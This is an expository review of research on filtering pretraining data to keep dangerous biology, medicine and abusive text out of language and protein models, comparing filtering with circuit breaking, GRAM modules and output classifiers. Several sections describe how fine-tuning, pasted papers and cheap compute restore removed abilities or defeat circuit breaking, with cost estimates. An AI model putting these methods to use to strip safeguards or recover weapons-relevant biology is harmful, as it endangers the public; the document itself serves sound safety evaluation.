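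By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead and the strong filter 46% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including the guessable ones. The two results are therefore closer than they first appear, although the comparison is rough. Chen and colleagues covered more kinds of weapon and used models of an undisclosed "medium" size. They also do not mention removing guessable questions, so guessing may account for part of the lead that remained after filtering.

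Their work on classifiers is a useful warning. They tested six methods of detecting harmful documents on documents that a model had written for the purpose. The best method, a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) prompted with a definition of harmful content, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

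When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check, models trained on the filtered data unexpectedly did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which they had compared the classifiers, and they chose the small model alone. They also found that an overly aggressive filter did the most harm in ordinary chemistry and biology, the retained subjects closest to what they wanted to remove.

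### Fine-tuning and circuit breaking

Chen and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of the removed ability an attacker can restore by training the model further. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. O'Brien and colleagues measured this recovery and compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be the most resistant of the post-training methods.

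Each layer of a network turns the text it is processing into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. In circuit breaking, the developer trains small sets of extra weights at several layers to change these activations when the text concerns a forbidden subject. The new activations should point at right angles to the old ones, so that later layers can no longer extract the information from them in the usual way. Activations for harmless text should stay the same.

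The team also tested a version with latent adversarial training. A program alters the model's activations during training to make the unwanted answer as likely as possible, and the model learns not to give that answer anyway.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores further, but filtering did better when the answer options were hidden. Filtering was stronger against one of two kinds of prompt attack, and circuit breaking was stronger against the other.

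Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues trained all the models on the forget-domain papers for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 305 million tokens. Models protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's scores after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. The team reports that filtering outperformed post-training methods by more than a factor of ten.

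Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text defeated circuit breaking. The protected models quickly regained their knowledge of the forget domain, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident.

The difference probably arises because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights and interferes with its use, so a little training can undo the interference. An attacker who starts from a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes more data and time.

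In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, the team says it was testing for resistance to tampering and does not expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The team hopes the filter will stop people who lack such data. The paper concedes that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many, and that anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost.

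Data may be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This protection depends on the field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with relevant data available, reversing a filter on viral proteins took only about $80 of computing time.

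### An attempt to teach false biology

A model with firm false beliefs about a subject might be even harder to retrain than one that knows nothing about it. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried the same approach for the forget domain, in addition to using the strong filter.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-domain papers in two ways. One version contained errors subtle enough that a non-expert would not notice them. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers then mixed the false papers into the midtraining data.

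The false papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn real biology during fine-tuning attacks, but the team found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the forget domain, whereas a model that had thoroughly learned the wrong answers should score below chance.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The false papers may have taught the models the vocabulary and style of the field, which helps with guessing. The team had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors were inconsistent across papers and could not form a coherent false belief. A better attempt would presumably start with a consistent set of false facts and base many documents on it. That would be much more work than filtering, and it would deliberately make the model untruthful, which conflicts with another requirement most developers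 have.

### When the passage is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of forget-domain papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help and a non-expert could answer easily, but only with the abstract. The models answered every question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

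The filtered models scored close to chance without the passage, but came close to the unfiltered model when they were given it. EleutherAI's post attributes the small remaining difference to the unfiltered model's background knowledge, which it can combine with the passage.

This is the expected result of removing documents on a single subject, because the model learns to find answers in a passage from millions of documents on other subjects, which the filter leaves in place. A developer who requires that the model's weights contain no weapons-related biology may have come close to meeting that requirement. But the model does not meet a requirement that it never help anyone with weapons-related biology, because it will help once someone pastes in a paper or connects a search engine.

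Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use an abstract supplied in the prompt, because it responds to the subject of the text, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract. The combination also resisted prompt and activation attacks better than either method alone. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and an abstract in the prompt can then supply the knowledge that filtering left out. No combination of defences held when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

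In 2025 the team did not consider this a serious problem, because a person who can search for a paper can read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026). He writes that he was thinking too much about the chatbots of the time, and that he now gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments, even though he knows how to program. By the same reasoning, an agent that can find a paper, understand it and plan the laboratory work gives more help than the paper alone. O'Brien now thinks filtering is not enough by itself for open-weight models, and worries that his work made it look better than it is.

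### Permission for some users

Many people, including vaccine researchers and public health officials, have good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses. A developer may therefore want a model that discusses the subject only with approved users. Filtering the training data cannot meet this requirement. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that a filter gives a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities. Offering a second set this way means training another model from scratch, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

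O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user. Those users would lose little because, as the open-book result shows, the filtered model can make good use of text in its prompt. The company could also withdraw access at any time, which it cannot do with knowledge stored in the weights. However, other users could still find a paper themselves and put it in the prompt.

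A developer could also train one filtered model, then continue training a copy on the removed documents and offer that copy only to registered biologists. This avoids a second full pretraining run. The fine-tuning experiments indicate that it would still take a lot of data, since training on 305 million tokens of relevant papers did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's level.

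Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a third approach, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). They add extra neurons to every layer of the network, with a separate group for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the general weights still help to predict it, but training updates only the virology group. Afterwards, the developer can delete that group or leave it in place for approved users. With four subjects, a single training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

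In tests on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group removed the subject about as well as filtering did. An attacker with a small amount of relevant data also had about as much difficulty restoring the subject as after filtering. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products.

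GRAM changes the training method, so it goes beyond data curation. Like a filter, it relies on sorting documents correctly by subject, so it will be affected by the same sorting mistakes. Neither method can cleanly remove a subject too closely tied to general knowledge, a problem that Anthropic's researchers describe as still open.

### What developers disclose

Filtering is now a recognised safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, listed it in *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) among the common ways for developers to limit what their models can do. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) reviews five current practices: pretraining filters, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

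When O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, several large developers had said they filtered harmful content from pretraining data. According to the paper, none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much text they removed or how they judged the result.

OpenAI's documentation for the open-weight model it released in 2025 mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, a leader of the *Deep Ignorance* project, called companies like OpenAI "incredibly secretive" and attributed this to competition and the risk of copyright claims.

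The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers still vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. O'Brien gives the example of Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models and said it filtered its training data to limit hacking ability. He finds the effect weak on the company's own private tests, and adds that this detail did not make the headlines.

The lack of detail matters because developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights (UK AI Security Institute, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026). Outsiders can assess this claim only if they know how much the filter removed and how the model behaves after fine-tuning. They cannot tell from the wording of a model's documentation whether its developer used a strong filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* or deleted a handful of websites.

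### The objections on cost and on hosted models

Scanning the corpus is a small part of the cost of filtering. Testing whether a filter works costs more, because each comparison requires training another model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 specialised chips for each full run, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A developer can improve a refusal policy within days of discovering a problem, but a mistake in the pretraining filter remains until the developer pretrains another model.

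This is a strong argument against relying on untested filters, but a weaker one against filtering itself, because large developers already train many small models and could include a filter in some of those runs. Biderman similarly told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could "absolutely" afford the work.

The loss of useful knowledge is a more serious drawback. Filtering did little damage to general abilities in the experiments, but the tests were mostly school and university exam questions. A biologist who uses a model for research needs it to have much more specialised knowledge, some of which the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

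Critics also question whether filtering is worthwhile for a hosted model. The company that runs such a model controls who can fine-tune it and can check every request and reply, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. The company can update these classifiers when it discovers a new attack. They also work when the dangerous information comes from a search engine, where filtering fails. If the classifiers are good enough, filtering seems to make the model know less science without making it safer.

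Classifiers are not always good enough. Anthropic says in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Classifiers can also be missing altogether. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors for 11 months. A model that never acquired dangerous knowledge still lacks it during such a lapse, or if someone steals the weights. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model fails to recover an ability under many kinds of tampering, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, which a developer could use to argue that the model is safe to deploy.

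For a hosted model, filtering is a worthwhile second line of defence if the developer can remove the subject without much harm to legitimate science. It will become less useful as models get better at finding and using information themselves.

Stronger models might also work out the missing facts without any source. When *Deep Ignorance* first appeared, a reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics may be able to reconstruct how a bomb works, even if every document about bombs is removed. The experiments cannot show whether this is right, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters that answers fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly is not capable of much original science. Current models are capable of it, and O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. To prevent reconstruction, a developer would also have to remove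 general chemistry and biology, which Chen and colleagues took care to preserve.

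## Removing medicine and viral proteins: model size, label errors and the cost of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter on models of a single size, so their results don't show whether filtering works better or worse in larger models. Two studies from 2026 trained models of several sizes. One filtered medicine out of the training data for language models, and the other filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein models. In both, filtering reduced capability more in larger models, but their findings conflict on how the effort needed to undo the filtering changes with model size.

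### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Biology, the subject closest to medicine, was part of the knowledge the models were meant to keep (the retain domain). They defined medicine by what would be useful in a clinic, which included symptoms, treatments and virology but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

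Many web pages are only partly medical. The researchers found at least one medical token in 77% of the documents. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter deleted a lot of non-medical text and still left medical phrases in the rest of the corpus.

A model can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on English documents that occasionally quoted a sentence of French, and the model learned some basic French.

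Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens instead of documents:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical token in the text, but the training program skips the penalty for predicting it.
- **Replacement** swaps the token for a blank placeholder and also skips the penalty.

In the sentence "The farmer took ibuprofen and mended the fence", loss masking means the model never trains to produce "ibuprofen". The word stays in the input while the model learns to predict what follows, so the model can still learn something about how people use it. Replacement removes the word from the input, but the model then has to learn from sentences with missing words. Both methods count as data curation in the wide sense, since loss masking gives individual tokens a weight of 0 and replacement rewrites the text.

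To compare token and document filters fairly, the researchers trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. They then measured each model's loss (its average prediction penalty) on medical and biological papers. At the same loss on medicine, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

### Compute slowdown

Losses are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted them into a "compute slowdown". This is the compute used to train the filtered model, divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. They estimated the second quantity from how steadily loss fell as compute grew across their unfiltered models.

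At 1.8 billion parameters, replacement produced a slowdown of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. The difference is smaller when expressed as model size, because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grew with roughly the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, while a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

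The exact figure of 7,000 deserves little weight, because it seems to depend on extending the trend below 61 million parameters, the size of the smallest model in the series. The finding that the slowdown grows with model size is better supported, because it appeared for both token and document filters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the paper on GRAM, also concludes that filtering scales favourably, because unfiltered models improve faster at the forbidden subject than filtered ones as they grow.

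The filter has to be in place from the start of training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was around ten times less effective when it began only after the first 40% of training. A developer who filters only the midtraining data should therefore expect a much weaker effect.

Compute slowdown measures how hard it is to learn medicine from the text the filter leaves behind, but someone with medical papers can teach the model far faster. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on such papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a forbidden subject. The model filtered by replacement needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, but the document-filtered one needed only 1.5 times as many. In *Deep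 Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, so their tenfold figure may not carry over to other subjects and tests.

### Medical exams and invented answers

The researchers also trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions so that they could handle the format, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Smaller models weren't useful for this test because, even without a filter, they had learned too little medicine to pass.

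The models' written answers were more worrying. The researchers gave chat-trained versions of the models common search-engine questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, but they did not usually reply that they didn't know. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

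Filtering can therefore meet a requirement that a model not know medicine while making it worse at answering truthfully. In a real product, the developer would want the model to decline medical questions, and it has to learn to do that separately.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model might need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford investigated this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse medical questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer ordinary requests. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the training with three random seeds.

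The model filtered by replacement refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did not learn to distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests well, and refused both at almost the same rate.

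Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy after replacement because the model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. A word like "catheter" stands out if the model has almost never trained on it. This would also explain why refusal is harder after document filtering, which leaves medical words scattered through the remaining text, so the model has seen them, but not often.

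Document filtering may have failed partly because of how the experiment was set up. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. A developer who has already filtered whole documents should test for excessive refusals but need not assume they are unavoidable.

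A model that easily learns to refuse questions about a removed subject may be less able to distinguish topics within it. A simple classifier using the activations of 61-million-parameter models was substantially worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers when the models were token-filtered than when they were unfiltered or document-filtered. Both topics are equally unfamiliar to a model that has seen neither, so it could learn to refuse all medical questions but would struggle with a rule that allows questions about migraine and forbids questions about viruses.

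### How to label tokens, and what mistakes cost

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and no large corpus comes with them. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used one built for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones. About 600 features remained. The labelling then took three steps:

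1. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
2. A neighbouring token also counted if at least one feature responded to it at all. Repeating this extended the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".
3. A small classifier learned from 8.2 million labelled tokens and then labelled the full corpus, because running the larger model on everything would have cost too much.

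The classifier combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, since the words on both sides of "virus" may be needed to tell whether it means a computer virus or a biological one. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, and its labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens.

To measure the effect of mistakes, the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. Flipping one label in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They filtered the corpus with each set of altered labels and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first extra errors and then levelled off, so improving a good classifier increases the slowdown more than improving a poor one.

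Random label flips are an imperfect model of real errors. They let through a little of every medical topic, whereas a real classifier may miss one topic almost entirely, perhaps because people discuss it in slang. The model could then learn the very topic the filter most needed to remove, even though its average loss on medicine hardly changed.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, the probability above which a token counts as medical. This raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose 20 of every 100 tokens are medical. A high threshold might catch 16 of them along with 2 harmless tokens, giving 80% recall and 89% precision. A low threshold might catch 19.8 along with 20 harmless ones, giving 99% recall and about 50% precision. The medical text left in the data falls from 4 tokens to 0.2, while the harmless text left falls only from 78 to 60.

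Rathi and Radford found that filtering with a low threshold works if the model is large enough. Larger models came closer to the desired combination of poor medical knowledge and good general knowledge, because a large model can learn a harmless subject from the text about it that the filter leaves in. However, more aggressive filters made models of a given size worse at everything.

Losing good tokens is likely to matter more when training text is scarce. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained for long enough on limited data benefit even from text that developers normally discard as poor, including documents with their words shuffled. If even such text is useful, deleting 20 good tokens to catch 4 bad ones is a substantial loss. The same ability to learn from limited or poor data could also make filtering less effective. Rathi and Radford acknowledge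 that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would start to become less effective again beyond some model size.

Rougher labels may also be good enough. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse at classifying tokens than those trained on token labels. The researchers also trained a stronger classifier on labels from a weaker one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weaker one on tokens but did worse than it on documents. This favours token filtering in subjects where experts can label only a little text.

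### Removing viruses from a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn by filling in hidden letters, much as other language models learn by predicting words. Biologists use these models to design proteins and to estimate which mutations will stop a protein from working. Developers usually release the weights, so anyone can modify the model, and any safeguard has to keep working after they do.

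Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained versions of a protein model called ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered corpus contained about 49.5 million proteins. The researchers removed four sets of proteins from it, each containing all the narrower ones:

| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
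|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

They also defined two even narrower tiers, one for pathogens on official control lists and one for influenza A, but used these only for testing. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

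The table below shows how the tier 1 filter affects the model's performance on viral proteins. Loss is measured in nats, and a higher loss means worse predictions of hidden amino acids. Rank agreement compares the model's ordering of mutations, from harmful to harmless, with laboratory measurements, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in rank agreement |
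|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in rank agreement are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On other proteins, the loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model at every size, and rank agreement hardly changed. Filtering also made the largest model 2.8 percentage points worse at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch. Each of these models comes from a single training run, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

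Among virus families with enough test sequences, the *Retroviridae*, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest tier 1 model's rise in loss. Rank agreement fell by 0.342 for this family, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. The filter barely changed the ability to rank influenza mutations, and a developer who reported only the average fall of 0.124 would hide this.

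The narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed. The broader tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3, but in the 650-million-parameter model it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A developer worried about human viruses could therefore get much of the effect by removing about one protein in 900. This narrow effect is encouraging for legitimate research, but it also means that a filter will probably have little effect on any family missing from its exclusion list.

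### The price of undoing a filter

Fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' average performance. In the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100 AI chip, which cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the ability to rank mutations took less computing. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at other proteins and still scored below the unfiltered models on a few individual laboratory tests.

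Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on harmless mutation data from non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap in rank agreement on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and kept a significant lead, so the filter still had an effect. But ordinary scientific work can restore some of what a filtered protein model lost. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such recovery when they fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia.

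These results matter because filtering is the usual safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3 removed many viral proteins from the training data of its open version, and found that this version became much worse at predicting viral mutations but hardly worse at predicting other mutations.

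Earlier tests had raised doubts about these filters. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the abilities its developers had tried to prevent. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may already contain useful signals about dangerous viruses. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests could not show how much ability the filter had removed or how much of that ability fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues could measure both because they had trained matching models with and without the filter.

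They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The estimate is based on the computing that O'Brien and colleagues reported for their fine-tuning attacks, roughly 10 hours on one H200 chip per attack, or $50 at $5 an hour. These attacks did not fully undo the filter, since the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. But several times as much training would still cost only a few hundred dollars, so the cost of computing is no real barrier for a model of that size.

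This is hard to reconcile with the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, in which co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts. The paper's own results support a weaker claim, because the filtered models did improve during fine-tuning.

Defenders of filtering can reply that suitable data is the scarce resource, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes someone already has it. This reply is weak for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are in public databases. It is stronger for text, where somebody has to find the relevant documents, separate them from harmless ones and know which are correct. But a filter can only remove what was in the training corpus, and most of that was already public. Secret or unpublished know-how may be very scarce,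 but an unfiltered model would lack it too, so its absence is not a benefit of filtering.

The expertise and work needed to assemble the data are therefore the main protection for a filtered text model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that when the data is public, filters slow down or deter attackers but do not block them. It notes that undoing a filter has "historically taken time and skill". Capable coding agents can supply some of both, so this protection is likely to weaken. A developer can still reasonably expect a filter to stop someone without training or patience, but not a well-organised group.

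### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up with unfiltered ones, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grew with model size.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much text the models trained on. In the medical study, Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while in the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues used about 315 billion tokens at every size. If every model needed the same number of tokens to recover, that number would be a smaller share of the training text for larger models in the medical study, but a constant share in the protein study.

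Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters and reported the number of tokens directly. They used roughly 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the shares can be calculated. The protein figures below are for the tier 0 filter and the group of viruses on which performance recovered most slowly. They are ranges because Glarou and Jaggi tested the models only at intervals.

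| Filter | Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, documents | 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Medicine, documents | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Medicine, tokens | 113 million | 0.16 million | 0.007% |
| Medicine, tokens | 1.03 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Viral proteins | 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| Viral proteins | 650 million | 920–1,050 million | 0.29–0.33% |
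| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% |

For document filtering, the number of tokens needed to undo the filter hardly changes with model size, but as a share of pretraining it falls to about a twelfth because the larger model had so much more pretraining. For token filtering, the number rises a little while the share still falls. Some of this rise may be because Glarou and Jaggi filtered more tokens at the largest size.

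In the protein models, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to undo the filter clearly increases between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Beyond that the ranges overlap, so the number may have stopped growing. Maiwald and colleagues' explanation is that larger models learn more from each step of fine-tuning but also have a larger gap to close. In their experiments, the gap grew faster than the learning per step. The medical results suggest that either effect can be the larger one, depending on the subject and how thoroughly the filter removes it.

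The medical models needed thousands of times fewer tokens than the protein models, probably more because of the test used than because of medicine itself. A medical model passed if it predicted medical journal articles as well as an unfiltered model trained on web pages. A small amount of fine-tuning can teach a model the style and vocabulary of journal articles, which may be enough to close the gap before it has learned much medicine. The counts in the table therefore probably understate how many tokens it takes to restore useful medical knowledge.

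For an attacker, the total cost matters more than the share of pretraining. A larger model needs more computing per token, so the total cost can rise even when the number of tokens does not. Restoring the protein models cost less than $2 at 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million and up to $79 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If a model 100 times larger than their largest also needed about a billion tokens, restoring it would cost around $8,000, which would deter some individuals but few organisations.

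Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the filter harder to undo by using the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model. That is over 20 times as many as after document filtering alone, but still only about as much text as 20 novels. The model lost little general ability. The approach goes beyond data curation because it changes the training method.

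## Not producing abusive or explicit material

Abusive text is harder to find in a corpus than text about medicine or virology, which have technical vocabularies. Abuse mostly uses ordinary words, so a word list couldn't catch a sentence like "nobody would miss you". Filtering toxic text makes a model less abusive on average, but people can still provoke the model into abuse, and the filters also remove harmless text by and about minorities.

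### How much abuse a filter prevents

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web pages, and three more on filtered versions of it. They scored the pages with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. It estimates the probability that readers would find a text rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The loosest filter removed documents that scored above 0.2, and the strictest removed those above 0.05.

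The test used 100,000 openings of web texts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), some toxic and some harmless. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and Perspective API scored the results. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. In the last two rows, a separate classifier also checked the output, and the model had up to four attempts to produce acceptable text.

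| Model | Documents kept | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Filter at 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Filter at 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Filter at 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Unfiltered, output check | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Filter at 0.05, output check | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

These rates look high because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. If all toxic openings were equally provocative, 87% and 41% would correspond to about 8% and 2% of single continuations being toxic. By the same calculation, the rate without any opening falls from about 0.7% to 0.16%. The strictest filter therefore cut the odds of toxicity to roughly a quarter, with or without a toxic opening. In theory, a filter that missed a quarter of all toxic text would have the same effect.

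This is a small benefit for discarding 78% of the corpus, especially since only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more. The remaining toxicity may come partly from insulting passages in long documents with low overall scores, and partly from the model combining harmless material in harmful ways. Checking the output worked better than the strictest filter and required no change to the training data.

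Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators rate samples from each model, with at least three people judging each sample. The annotators confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest measures, they considered most of the continuations with high classifier scores harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who relied on the classifier alone would keep removing harmless text to lower the score.

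The strictest filter also made the model predict web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Much of this damage may come from training on fewer documents, although the researchers saw no sign of overfitting.

### What filtering did to text by and about minorities

The unfiltered DeepMind model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for actresses rose more. Among ethnic groups, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans.

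Filtering also hurt the model's performance on African-American English, widening an existing gap with white-aligned English, the varieties associated with white Americans. African-American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents, and the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in it, compared with 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English.

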